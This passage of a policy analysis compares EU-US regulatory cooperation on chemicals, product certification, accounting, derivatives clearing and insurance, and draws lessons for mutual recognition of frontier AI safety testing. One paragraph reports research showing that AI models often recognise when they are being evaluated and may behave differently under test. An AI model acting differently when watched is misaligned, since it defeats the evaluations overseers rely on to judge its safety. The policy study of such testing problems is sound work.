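*Environmental protection under TTIP*, from Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), attributes the large number of materials that are legal in America but banned in the EU to these opposite approaches. But TSCA is only one of many American laws on chemicals, and companies also withdraw substances because the EPA pressures them or because they fear lawsuits. At the time of the TTIP negotiations, nobody had systematically compared how well the two systems as a whole protected people.

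Congress reformed TSCA in 2016 with support from both parties. The EPA must now rule on the safety of each new chemical before a company can sell it. It can order tests without first finding a risk, and it no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy. It must also review existing chemicals, starting with the highest-priority ones. But Congress did not adopt "no data, no market", so a company can keep selling an existing chemical without submitting a basic set of safety data. The EPA also still has to find an unreasonable risk before it can restrict an existing chemical.

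The gap is narrower for frontier AI because regulators in the EU, California and New York can all expect some evidence from the largest developers, while the EPA often had none from chemical makers.

### Lobbying against REACH, and the TTIP talks

The Bush administration campaigned against REACH while Europe was drafting it. Secretary of State Colin Powell sent cables asking American embassies to raise objections with European governments, and officials from the Commerce Department, USTR and the EPA joined the effort. In April 2004 Congressman Henry Waxman released a staff report, based on internal documents, that showed how closely the administration had worked with the chemical industry. In June 2006 the American mission in Brussels and those of a dozen other countries, including Japan, India and Brazil, jointly asked the European Parliament to reconsider parts of the draft.

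The Commission did soften REACH. Between its draft of May 2003 and its formal proposal that October, it cut the estimated direct cost to industry from €12.6 billion to €2.3 billion, largely by exempting polymers and asking for less data on small volumes. As with the simplification of the AI Act, it is hard to tell how much American pressure contributed. The leaders of Germany, France and Britain had written to the Commission in September 2003 with similar complaints on behalf of their own chemical companies. Despite this pressure, REACH kept the requirement that companies supply data before selling their chemicals.

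TTIP's negotiators took up chemicals ten years later, when REACH was in force and Congress was still debating how to reform TSCA. In a position paper, the EU (2014) conceded that "neither full harmonisation nor mutual recognition seems feasible". The Commission had just reviewed REACH and decided not to amend it. The American reform bill contained no general duty to register substances and nothing like Europe's authorisation system. This left little to recognise mutually, because American law did not require companies to obtain a registration that they could offer European officials. The Commission's head of unit for REACH, Klaus Berend, told a European Parliament committee the same, according to EurEau's *ENVI questions European Commission negotiators on TTIP*.

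The EU instead proposed four kinds of cooperation that would leave both laws alone:

- Regulators would consult each other on which chemicals to assess first and on how to assess them.
- Both sides would apply the United Nations system for classifying and labelling chemicals more widely. In the United States, only the workplace safety agency had adopted it.
- They would talk early about new concerns, such as nanomaterials and chemicals that disrupt hormones.
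- They would look into exchanging confidential data.

The last of these was difficult because the American agencies wanted full test reports, which the European authorities did not normally hold. The companies owned the reports and shared them among themselves. The EU also wasn't sure how far American law let the EPA give confidential information to a foreign authority. To swap unpublished test results with CAISI, the AI Office would have to settle similar questions about who owns the results and who may see them.

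The EU also asked American agencies to monitor what individual states were doing on chemicals and report the states' draft measures to Europe. This was meant to give the EU warning of state laws without binding the states. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which saw REACH as the stronger law, summed up its view in the title of its 2016 paper, *The Incompatible Chemistry Between the EU and the US*. The TTIP talks collapsed before the two sides could put even the modest proposals into a treaty.

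### The Mutual Acceptance of Data

Chemical regulators had by then been sharing test results for more than 30 years. In the late 1970s TSCA and a new European directive threatened companies with having to run two sets of experiments on the same substance. Governments took the problem to the OECD, which adopted the Mutual Acceptance of Data in 1981. The system works in three steps:

1. Experts from the member countries agree on a guideline for each type of test. There are about 150, according to slides from Concawe, the European oil industry's environmental research body. The guideline for a 28-day oral toxicity study, for example, covers how many rats to use, how to dose them and which organs to examine.
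2. The laboratory follows the OECD's principles of Good Laboratory Practice, which require records complete enough for an inspector to reconstruct the study. National authorities inspect the laboratories. Since 1989, as the OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021) explains, governments have also had a framework for recognising each other's inspections.
3. If a study meets both conditions, every participating government has to accept the data and cannot ask the company to repeat the work.

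Under the 1981 decision, governments accept the data "for purposes of assessment", but they do not have to agree on what it means. If a study finds that a solvent damages rats' livers at a certain dose, a company can send that study to both Helsinki and Washington. European officials might restrict the solvent, while the EPA might decide that workers' exposure is too low to matter. Both decisions would comply with the agreement, and no one would have to repeat the study.

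The inspections began because American officials discovered in the 1970s that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which ran a large share of the country's toxicology studies, had been fabricating results. A written method would not have prevented this, because the laboratory could have falsely claimed to follow it.

All 38 OECD members and seven other countries, including India, Brazil and Argentina, take part in the Mutual Acceptance of Data system. The OECD's *Testing of chemicals* credits the system with saving around €309 million a year. That is probably too high, because the figure comes from the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019), which attributes the savings to all of the organisation's work on chemicals. An earlier OECD estimate for this wider programme, using data from 2006 to 2008, was €177 million after deducting the cost of taking part. Concawe's slides put the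 savings from Mutual Acceptance of Data alone at €150 million or more.

Even the lowest of these figures is a good return for an arrangement that required neither side to rewrite its chemicals law. Governments wanted to avoid trade barriers, but they left the methods to chemical safety experts and worked through a body with many members. This supports the case for giving AI testing to a specialist organisation. Chase and Pelkmans (2015) call the system a success, but one that took decades, in *This time it's different*, a paper on regulatory cooperation in TTIP.

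### The 1998 agreement

In the 1990s trade officials tried to have each side accept the other's certificates as well as its data. Business leaders lobbied for "one standard, one test, accepted everywhere". After four years of negotiation, the two sides signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 with separate annexes for six industries. For most of these, each government would name laboratories at home that could certify products against the other side's rules. The *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement* expressly leaves each side's standards and technical regulations in place.

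| Annex | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | In use since December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | In use since December 2000 |
| Recreational craft | In use from June 2000 until 2006, when the EU added noise and emissions rules that the annex did not cover |
| Electrical safety | Never in use; the EU suspended it in January 2003 |
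| Medical devices | Abandoned in 2003 after an extended trial period |
| Medicine factory inspections | Dormant until 2017; complete for human medicines since July 2019 |

Chase and Pelkmans calculate that the annexes that worked covered only a fifth of the trade the negotiators had in mind. Telecommunications was an easy case because manufacturers were already moving to international standards. NIST still supports the annexes on telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility.

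The three annexes that failed also all covered industries that the EU had brought into the talks in 1995, because European companies were competitive in them and it wanted a balanced package. Pelkmans and Correia de Brito (2015), in *Transatlantic MRAs*, observe that the problems were concentrated in these industries. This counts against the argument that trade ministers can get a safety agreement by bargaining across subjects. They did strike such a bargain in 1998, but the American regulators who had to carry it out gained nothing from Europe's concessions on telephones.

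### Why OSHA refused European certifiers

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Labor Department, requires an independent laboratory to approve most electrical equipment for American workplaces. OSHA visits each laboratory before recognising it and audits it every year. Europe lets manufacturers declare most such equipment safe themselves. Under the 1998 agreement, European governments were to inspect laboratories in their own countries against OSHA's criteria, and OSHA was to rely on those inspections.

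According to an OECD paper, *Contribution of mutual recognition to IRC*, the EU sent applications to OSHA through 15 member states without reviewing them much, and most were not in English. OSHA rejected a number of them because they were incomplete or not in English. It insisted on making its own visits and began charging for them in October 2000. In the *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations*, European ministers accused the United States of failing to carry out the agreement.

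The Europeans had the better case on the wording, because the annex says OSHA "shall rely on" European authorities for the visits. But OSHA would have had to answer for any worker electrocuted by a machine approved by a laboratory it had never seen. If the two sides had trusted each other more, officials could have sorted out translations and missing pages in the joint committee that the annex set up for such problems. The American electrical industry did not want to help, because OSHA's requirements gave it some protection from foreign competitors.

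The Commission tried again in 2007 through the newly created Transatlantic Economic Council, asking OSHA to accept manufacturers' own declarations of conformity, as Europe does. The Council put the request on its agenda, and at its May 2008 meeting the US Secretary of Labor announced that OSHA would ask the public for evidence. OSHA studied the request for two years and turned it down in *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010).

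OSHA's reasons were mostly legal and practical. Its statute requires "a high degree" of protection for workers, and OSHA needed substantial evidence that any new rule would provide it. The EU had supplied no statistics on its own system that OSHA found convincing. European inspectors around the Baltic had reported that 5% to 10% of the products they checked had faults serious enough to endanger people, though OSHA treated this as anecdotal. Self-declaration also depends on catching dangerous products after they go on sale, and OSHA has no power to recall them. OSHA estimated that policing such a system would cost $360 million a year, when its total budget was $558 million and its laboratory programme cost about $1 million.

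The trade forum got OSHA to reopen the question and explain its position in detail, but it could not supply the missing evidence, money or legal powers. Little has changed since. Orgalim (2023), which represents European technology manufacturers, found that OSHA recognised only three of about 160 EU machinery certifiers.

By 2004, the Commission had decided to seek no more agreements of this type with the United States unless the two sides had first aligned their rules. It noted that "political agreements cannot guarantee their implementation" where an independent agency is responsible. An agreement that year on 49 types of marine equipment fitted the new policy. It was easy to conclude because both sides already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organization.

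### How the medicines annex came back

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its European counterparts inspect medicine factories to check that each batch contains what it should and nothing else. Under the 1998 annex, they would have relied on each other's inspections after a three-year trial period. The FDA first had to study the laws and practices of 15 EU countries to decide whether each country's system was equivalent to its own, and it complained that it had no money for the work. Canada assessed the same 15 countries within its own, shorter trial period, so the task was possible for a regulator that wanted to do it. The annex never came fully into force.

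Over the next 15 years, more factories supplying both markets were in countries such as India and China, and inspectors sent to Belgium were unavailable for the places that worried the FDA most. In 2012 Congress gave the agency clear authority to rely on foreign inspections. From 2014 FDA staff accompanied European auditors examining national inspectorates, and European officials assessed the FDA in return.

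The two sides rewrote the annex in 2017. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) records how it then came into use country by country. The EU recognised the FDA in June 2017, and the FDA recognised a first group of countries, including France, Italy and Spain, that November. It approved Germany only in June 2019 and the last country, Slovakia, on 11 July 2019. The agreement allowed for termination if the FDA had not finished by 15 July, as RAPS's *Germany joins EU-US GMP mutual recognition pact* (2019) notes. According to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*, the FDA needed five years for all 28 member states.

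Since then, companies have not had to retest American medicines for people on arrival in Europe if the maker has done the required checks in the United States. Each side can still inspect any factory on the other's territory if it has a reason to. The Commission presented the result as a milestone in its trade talks with the Trump administration, according to WiredGov's *EU-U.S. trade talks*. Trade officials helped by setting a deadline, but inspectors did the work that made the agreement possible.

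The arrangement has also outlasted several trade disputes. The EMA reports that the FDA finished assessing Europe's veterinary medicine regulators on 29 May 2026, while the two governments were arguing over tariffs and digital rules. The arrangement does not yet cover human vaccines or products made from blood plasma.

Aviation regulators have gone further in some ways. Chase and Pelkmans describe an agreement under which American and European authorities accept each other's safety certificates for Boeing and Airbus aircraft, even though their governments were then fighting over subsidies to the two companies. But after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the European regulator insisted on doing its own review of the design before it let the aircraft fly again.

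### How settled the testing of frontier models is

Regulators can evidently share evidence without sharing rules, but in these cases both sides agreed on how to produce it. Toxicologists in Helsinki and Washington agree on how to run a rat study, and inspectors from both sides agree on what a clean production line looks like. OSHA and the Commission, by contrast, disagreed over whether the equipment needed independent testing. To share evidence on frontier AI, regulators would need test methods that they all considered sound.

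Those methods are still being developed. The Code of Practice calls for state-of-the-art evaluations but does not set a fixed protocol. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean of the Oxford Internet Institute and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing language models. Only 16% came with statistical tests, so readers often could not tell whether one model had beaten another by chance. Most of these benchmarks concern ordinary abilities rather than catastrophic risks, but safety testers use many of the same techniques.

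In biology, assessments of AI can depend heavily on the choice of test. In April 2025 the research group SecureBio and its partners reported in *Virology Capabilities Test* that OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% of difficult questions about laboratory work correctly. Expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities. That summer, the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt the steps for making a virus in a real laboratory. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

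A regulator that relied on the written test might have called the models of 2025 dangerous, while one that relied on the laboratory trial might have seen no cause for alarm. Both results could be correct, since answering questions about an experiment is different from helping a beginner carry it out. The trial might also have missed a small effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. Newer models are much more capable, so neither result is a good guide to the risk today. But the AI Office and an American authority would still have to agree on which kind of test measures this risk before they could accept each other's data on it.

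A further problem, with no equivalent in toxicology, is that AI models may behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best models could tell them apart much better than chance, though not as well as people could. According to Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, the outside evaluator Apollo Research noticed that the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. That month, experts from many countries also warned in the *International AI Safety Report* that reliable testing before release had become harder for this reason.

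Requiring regulators to accept a foreign test as final would therefore be premature for most of the dangers that the AI Act and the state laws cover. The case for avoiding repeat tests is also weaker for AI than for chemicals. A two-year cancer study uses at least 400 rats, and repeating it usually adds little information. But a second team testing an AI model may find an ability that the first team missed, and that finding is worth much more than the computing time.

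Some evidence is closer to being ready. In many cyberattack tests, the model either breaks into the target system or does not, so two laboratories can at least agree on what counts as success. A failure is harder to interpret, because the testers may have given the model too little time or poor tools. Inspections of how a developer guards its model weights resemble factory inspections more than laboratory tests, and information security already has established standards and experienced auditors. But AI evaluators do not yet appear to face regular government inspections, as toxicology laboratories do.

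Toxicologists validate a new method by having several laboratories try it on the same substances and comparing the results. The international network of AI institutes runs joint tests that are an early version of this. A test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks would be ready for mutual acceptance once American, British and EU teams could run it separately on the same model, reach the same result, and agree that they had tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do.

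## Financial services: how regulators came to accept each other's rules

Chemical regulators accept each other's test results, but financial regulators have gone further and sometimes accept compliance with each other's rules. Since 2007 they have reached such arrangements on company accounts, derivatives and insurance.

Conditions in finance were unusually good for getting regulators to accept each other's rules. Both sides of the Atlantic have specialist regulators that can write binding rules, inspect firms and punish them. The largest banks operate on both sides, so every mismatch between the rules costs them money, and they lobby to remove it. Financial failures also spread quickly across the Atlantic. AIG, an American insurer, nearly collapsed in September 2008, largely because of contracts arranged by a unit with a big London office. Several of the banks that received the most from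 its American rescue were European.

### Company accounts

A foreign company that listed its shares in New York once had to show what its results would have been under American accounting rules, known as US GAAP. This *reconciliation* was expensive and could be embarrassing. In 1993 Daimler-Benz became the first German company to list there. For that year it reported a profit of 615 million marks under German rules and a loss of 1.8 billion marks under American rules.

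The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, had little reason to give this up while European countries used many different accounting rules. In 2002 the EU decided that, from 2005, its listed companies would have to use a single set, the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). These are written by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body in London. Other new EU laws required foreign companies with securities listed in Europe to use IFRS too, unless the European Commission found their home standards equivalent. American companies listed in Europe now faced the same burden as European companies listed in New York.

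The IASB and its American counterpart agreed in 2002 to bring their standards closer together. In 2005 the SEC's chief accountant laid out the steps that would let the agency drop reconciliation by 2009. Trade officials joined in later, when the April 2007 framework that created the Transatlantic Economic Council included the same goal and date. This gave political backing to a plan the SEC already had.

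SEC staff then reviewed the accounts of more than 100 foreign companies that used IFRS. In July 2007, the agency published its proposal, *Acceptance From Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements*. The commissioners approved it on 15 November, according to Troutman's *GAAP Reconciliation Eliminated for IFRS Financial Statements*.

According to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Adopts Rules Eliminating US GAAP Reconciliation for IFRS Financial Statements*, the SEC would accept only the IASB's version of the standards, not the EU's, which differed slightly. Mondaq's *Countdown To The Elimination Of US GAAP Reconciliation Requirements* explains that the EU gave companies more freedom in accounting for hedges, contracts that offset a financial risk. The SEC gave companies already using that freedom two more years, provided they showed how their figures differed from the IASB's version. The SEC was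 therefore deferring to an international standard that Europe had adopted, which was easier to defend in the US than deferring to the EU.

The Commission found US GAAP equivalent in December 2008. American companies still use US GAAP, and the two sets of standards never fully merged.

### Derivatives and the dispute over clearing houses

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Before 2008 banks traded many of them privately, and regulators could not see who owed what to whom. In 2009 the G20 countries agreed to move standard contracts into clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and pay one if the other goes bankrupt. A clearing house collects *margin*, a deposit meant to cover its likely losses while it closes a bankrupt trader's positions.

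Congress turned this promise into law in 2010, and the EU did so in 2012. A contract between a bank in Paris and one in New York could fall under both laws, and each law could require the banks to use a clearing house that its own authorities had approved. If no clearing house had both approvals, the banks could not comply with both laws.

On 11 July 2013 the European Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the main American derivatives regulator, published a plan called the Path Forward. Officials had found many of their rules "essentially identical" (CFTC, 2013). Where such rules covered contracts outside clearing houses, CFTC staff would not recommend action against a firm that followed the European version. For other duties the CFTC offered *substituted compliance*, its term for something close to equivalence. If only one side exempted a cross-border trade from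 clearing, the stricter rule would apply.

Some doubted that the plan would work. *Cross-border OTC reforms*, a commentary on the trade site Risk.net, argued that equivalence testing would fail without working European rules. The officials had found one material difference between their rules for clearing houses, which was the amount of initial margin required, and they did not settle it until February 2016.

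European rules required enough margin on exchange-traded contracts to cover two days of losses, while the American minimum was one day. Price swings tend to grow with the square root of time, so covering two days takes about 40% more margin than covering one. But American clearing houses collected margin on each customer's position separately, which was stricter than in Europe, where clearing houses could offset customers against each other. Suppose a broker has one customer who would lose $1 million if oil rose sharply and another who would lose the same amount if it fell. An American clearing house would collect $2 million, while a European one could collect almost nothing.

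Each side could therefore fairly say that its own rule was safer. Massad (2016), in *Statement of Chairman Timothy Massad Regarding Common Approach for Transatlantic CCPs*, explained that American rules usually produced more margin for customers' accounts and European rules more for the accounts of the clearing houses' own members. Each side made changes where its own rules usually produced less margin. American clearing houses that wanted access to Europe would collect two days' margin on their members' own positions. The EU consulted on letting its clearing houses use the American method for customers, and in April 2016 it changed its rules to permit this.

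The CFTC's *The U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the European Commission* (2016) lists two more conditions for the American clearing houses. They had to limit how far their margin demands would rise in a crisis, when traders are short of cash, and to hold enough money to survive the default of two large members. Contracts on American farm products traded and cleared within the United States were exempt. The clearing houses' internal rules had to meet these conditions, so Congress did not have to change any law and the CFTC did not have to impose the European requirement on everyone it regulated.

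### The insurance agreement of 2017

Reinsurers sell insurance to insurers. A Florida company that covers homes against hurricanes may buy protection from a reinsurer in Munich in case too many claims arrive at once. According to vLex's *The US And EU Finalize A Covered Agreement On Insurance And Reinsurance*, American state laws historically required foreign reinsurers to deposit enough collateral in the United States to cover everything they might owe there. European companies complained about this for years. Meanwhile, under a new EU insurance law, Solvency II, American insurers operating in Europe might have to meet European capital and reporting requirements for their worldwide business.

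Insurance is the closest of the three cases to frontier AI, because the states write most of the American rules. A 2010 statute authorised the Treasury and USTR to negotiate a "covered agreement" on insurance with foreign governments. It also let a federal office override state laws that both conflicted with the agreement and treated foreign insurers worse than American ones. The talks with the EU ran from February 2016 to January 2017, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Covered Agreement Fact Sheet* (2017).

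According to the U.S. Treasury's *U.S.-EU Covered Agreement*, the EU exempted American insurers from its worldwide requirements. In return, European reinsurers that met agreed standards would no longer have to post collateral under state law. The agreement also covered information sharing between supervisors. McIntyre's *Bilateral Insurance Agreement between US & EU Signed* (2017) reports that a joint committee would oversee the agreement, which would apply in full after about five years.

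The Obama administration negotiated the agreement, and the Trump administration signed it in September 2017. Robert Lighthizer, then US Trade Representative, praised it for sparing American insurers "potentially redundant EU regulatory requirements" (USTR 2017). State regulators remained the primary supervisors of insurance, but the states had until September 2022 to change their collateral rules or risk a federal override, and they made the changes.

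This is a success for trade officials, since USTR helped negotiate a binding agreement on rules that the states controlled. USTR could do so because Congress had given it that authority six years earlier, and because state regulators faced a deadline backed by federal law.

### Making and withdrawing an equivalence decision

The insurance agreement binds both sides. An equivalence decision is a unilateral act of the EU, even when it follows long negotiations. For American clearing houses it involved four steps:

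1. The European Commission compared the American rules with the EU's, asking whether they achieved the same results.
2. Representatives of the member states voted on the Commission's draft.
3. The Commission adopted the decision, in March 2016.
4. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, recognised individual clearing houses, after arranging with the CFTC to share information about them.

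The Commission can attach conditions or an expiry date, and it can amend or repeal its decision by a similar procedure without the foreign government's consent. It repealed decisions for the first time in July 2019, when it stopped recognising the rules on credit-rating agencies in Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore as equivalent to the EU's. The EU had tightened its rules, and these countries had not done the same.

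The unilateral form favours the side whose market the other needs more. Gibson Dunn (2016), a law firm, explained that after a refusal, American clearing houses could not have cleared privately traded derivatives in Europe, and European firms would probably have left them to avoid heavy capital charges. The CFTC also had leverage, because European clearing houses wanted American customers. This rough balance helps explain why both sides changed their margin rules.

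Switzerland had a weaker position. In June 2019 the Commission let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges as equivalent expire because talks on a broader treaty between Switzerland and the EU had stalled, not because Swiss share-trading rules had become worse. The Swiss government retaliated by barring EU exchanges from trading Swiss shares, and much of that trading moved to Zurich. The episode shows why smaller countries distrust equivalence and why the threat to withdraw it does not always work.

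### The Treasury's refusal in TTIP

The EU wanted to make this kind of cooperation more dependable by putting financial regulation into TTIP. The US Treasury refused. It was willing to discuss market access, such as the right of a foreign bank to open branches, but wanted regulation to stay with the regulators, who already met bilaterally and in the G20 and the Financial Stability Board. Treasury Secretary Jack Lew also feared that trade talks would create pressure to weaken the reforms Congress had passed after the crisis. American consumer groups agreed with him, while many banks on both sides of the Atlantic wanted finance included.

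The Commission answered in a January 2014 paper that it did not want to negotiate the content of either side's rules. It proposed that each side consult the other before adopting a rule that affected it, check existing rules for unnecessary barriers, and follow common guidelines for judging equivalence. It argued that cooperation had been improvised and often came too late, and the clearing-house dispute was good evidence for that. The EU also tried, unsuccessfully, to change American minds by withholding its offer on access to its financial markets.

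Events mostly supported the Treasury's position. Regulators settled the clearing-house dispute during the TTIP negotiations, and their settlement survived the collapse of those talks. The EU was right about the delay, but a consultation duty in a treaty probably would not have made regulators agree on margin any faster.

The regulators began a regular dialogue in 2002, and in 2016 the two sides strengthened it and renamed it the Joint EU-US Financial Regulatory Forum. The Treasury and the Commission chair it, and the agencies that apply the rules attend, including the Federal Reserve, the SEC, the CFTC and their European counterparts. The forum has met under both Democratic and Republican administrations. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on the EU-U.S. Joint Financial Regulatory Forum* (2024) describes a meeting in the last weeks of the Biden administration, and the U.S. Treasury's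 *Joint Statement on the EU-U.S. Joint Financial Regulatory Forum* (2025) describes one a year later under Trump.

Participants in the EU-U.S. Joint Financial Regulatory Forum mostly exchange views, but they can also make commitments that are within their power to keep. At the June 2026 meeting, the EU welcomed the SEC's commitment to prepare a recommendation for an exemption from American registration rules, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Joint Statement on the EU-U.S. Joint Financial Regulatory Forum* (2026). The exemption would help European authorities rescue a failing bank by turning its debts into new securities. Officials at the meeting also discussed the use of AI in financial services, but not the safety duties of model developers.

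### Posner and Newman on European capacity

The American political scientist Elliot Posner argued in *Making Rules for Global Finance* (2009) that the United States began to accommodate Europe because the EU had been building central financial rules and institutions since the late 1990s. American regulators had previously been able to apply their rules to European firms with few consequences, because Europe had no common rule to apply in return. Once the EU could restrict American firms across its whole market, American regulators had a reason to negotiate. Posner and Abraham Newman developed the argument in *International Interdependence and Regulatory Power* (2011), arguing that a large market gives a government influence only if it also has the legal authority and institutions to control access to that market.

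The timing fits this explanation. The SEC made its plan to drop reconciliation after the EU adopted IFRS, and the Treasury and USTR notified Congress of the planned insurance talks only weeks before Solvency II took effect. There were also other causes. By 2007 American exchanges were worried about losing foreign listings to London, so the SEC had its own reasons to cut costs for European companies. It is also easier to find the effect in disputes that ended in agreement than to show that agreement usually follows.

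Their theory predicts accommodation, but accommodation can still produce poor regulation. In 2002 the EU adopted a law that threatened American investment banks with European supervision of their entire groups unless they had equivalent supervision at home. No American agency supervised these groups as a whole, so in 2004 the SEC created a voluntary programme to do it. The five largest investment banks joined, including Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, and European authorities accepted the arrangement. Both banks failed or needed rescue in 2008. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme that September, concluding that voluntary regulation did not work.

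### Drift in the Basel bank capital rules

Capable regulators on both sides are not enough to produce common rules, even for bank capital. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors do. Central banks and supervisors agree on minimum levels in the Basel Committee, which has no power to enforce them. In December 2017 the committee completed Basel III, its response to the financial crisis. Nearly nine years later, the United States and the EU have still not applied the same version.

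In July 2023, American regulators first proposed rules to implement the 2017 package. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that the proposal would have raised the requirements for affected banks by an estimated 16%, and that a 2024 revision cut the increase to 9% for the very largest. Neither version became final. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) describes a second full attempt, published on 19 March 2026.

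The new version would lower capital requirements instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* estimates that recent American proposals and rules would together reduce required core capital by 5.6% to 7.9%, depending on the type of bank. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*).

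Europe has applied most of the package since January 2025 but has repeatedly deferred the part on trading risks, as A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on market risk prudential requirements for EU banks* (2026) notes. EU law allows the Commission to postpone or temporarily change the trading rules if other countries depart significantly from the Basel standard, according to a text published by the Council of the EU. In June 2026 the Commission used this power to ease the rules from January 2027 to the end of 2029. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to see what the United States and Britain would do, and that Europe's governments and Parliament had six months to veto the change.

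The temporary relief may become permanent. Wilkes (2026), in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*, reports that the Commission intended to start work on new trading rules later in the year to keep European banks on equal terms with American ones. Another dispute concerns the "output floor", which stops a bank from using its own risk models to cut its capital requirement below 72.5% of the standard formula's result. The US has rejected the floor, which Wilkes (2026), in *Europe's next chore*, says leaves Europe with difficult choices. The EU has also departed from the standards, and in 2014 the Basel Committee rated its version of earlier Basel III rules "materially non-compliant".

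In the clearing-house dispute, each side moved towards the other's stricter rule, whereas with Basel each has used the other's leniency to justify its own. One reason for the difference is that American clearing houses stood to lose European business if they did not tighten their margin rules, while a country that ignores Basel loses very little and its banks may gain.

### From clearing houses to frontier AI

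Like the big banks, the leading AI developers sell on both sides of the Atlantic, and a serious failure at one of them could harm people far from its headquarters. But in each finance agreement, European officials dealt with an American authority that could make binding rules for the firms involved or override the regulators that did. The United States has no federal AI regulator with such powers. CAISI can test models but cannot order a developer to change one.

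This reverses the situation that Posner and Newman described. Europe lacked a central authority in the 1990s, just as the United States now lacks one for frontier AI. By their logic the EU should now have the stronger bargaining position, since it can restrict access to its market while Washington has no AI safety rule from which Europeans need relief. But the Trump administration has responded with tariffs and threats instead of setting up a rival regulator. Those can win a concession, but they leave the AI Office with no American supervision to recognise.

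Frontier AI also has no equivalent of margin, where officials could calculate in dollars how much each side's method collected and see which was stricter for which account. Regulators could compare deadlines for reporting AI incidents almost as easily, but nobody has a similar measure of how well a developer has reduced the risk that its model will help someone build a weapon. There is not yet an international standard for frontier safety as widely used as IFRS was in 2007.

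In 2016, the EU accepted American rules on the condition that each clearing house fill specified gaps in its own rulebook. The same approach could work for AI even without a federal regulator. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a developer added a European requirement to its framework, such as testing for harmful manipulation, the state's attorney general might be able to penalise it for skipping the test, although the law's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover manipulation. The EU's AI Office could then give some weight to California's supervision when deciding how closely to inspect that company, without formally declaring the two laws equivalent.

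Formal equivalence would require more. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has no procedure for it, so the EU would have to amend the law. Congress could create an American counterpart, for instance through the Schatz-Warner bill for an AI Safety Board. The SEC's failed programme is a warning that such a board would need the power to inspect and penalise developers, and enough qualified staff to do both. European officials would need evidence that it had them before relying on its judgment about a dangerous model.

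## Who can make a binding commitment on each side

Two governments that want common safety rules can still fail to make any that last, because the officials who negotiate may have no power over the rules. In the United States, the president, Congress and the states share that power. In the EU, the Commission shares it with the European Parliament and the member governments, and judges can overturn what any of them agree to.

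### What a president can promise alone

American presidents make most international agreements without the Senate's consent. Such an *executive agreement* can bind the United States internationally, but in most fields the president can only promise what existing law lets federal agencies do. The 1998 agreement on product testing needed no vote in Congress because the agencies involved could already accept outside certificates.

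A president could promise that CAISI would share its test results with the AI Office, or that the Commerce Department would warn Europe before cutting off its access to an American model. A successor could end either arrangement. No president can use an executive agreement to make OpenAI test its models or pay a fine, because that takes an act of Congress. For large trade deals, Congress used to guarantee the president a vote without amendments, but let that procedure lapse in 2021. European negotiators would therefore have to expect Congress to rewrite any deal they reached.

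State law is a further obstacle, because a president who tried to set aside California's SB 53 through an agreement with Brussels would probably lose in court. The Supreme Court did let executive agreements override a California law in 2003. That law made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Nazi era, and the Court found that it interfered with presidential agreements on compensating victims. But in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the justices refused to let President George W. Bush order Texas courts to reconsider a Mexican citizen's conviction, and they described the earlier cases on executive agreements as a narrow group about settling claims.

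Congress can override state law, but even Congress cannot order state officials to run a federal programme. It could end California's incident-reporting requirement, for example, but could not make the state's Office of Emergency Services process European incident reports.

Trade negotiators have sometimes secured commitments from US states by asking them first. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on government purchasing, 37 states, including California, New York and Illinois, opened some of their contracts to foreign bidders after their governors consented. But while governors have considerable control over what their states buy, they cannot rewrite a safety statute.

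### Attempts to override the state laws

A single federal rule would give Europe one American counterpart, and the Trump administration has wanted such a rule for other reasons. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. According to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, by the think tank Center for American Progress, House Republican leaders considered trying again that November through the annual defence bill. Congress left the override of state laws out of that bill.

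Trump then acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that a December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The article also describes a policy statement the FTC proposed in July 2026, under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the FTC can override state law.

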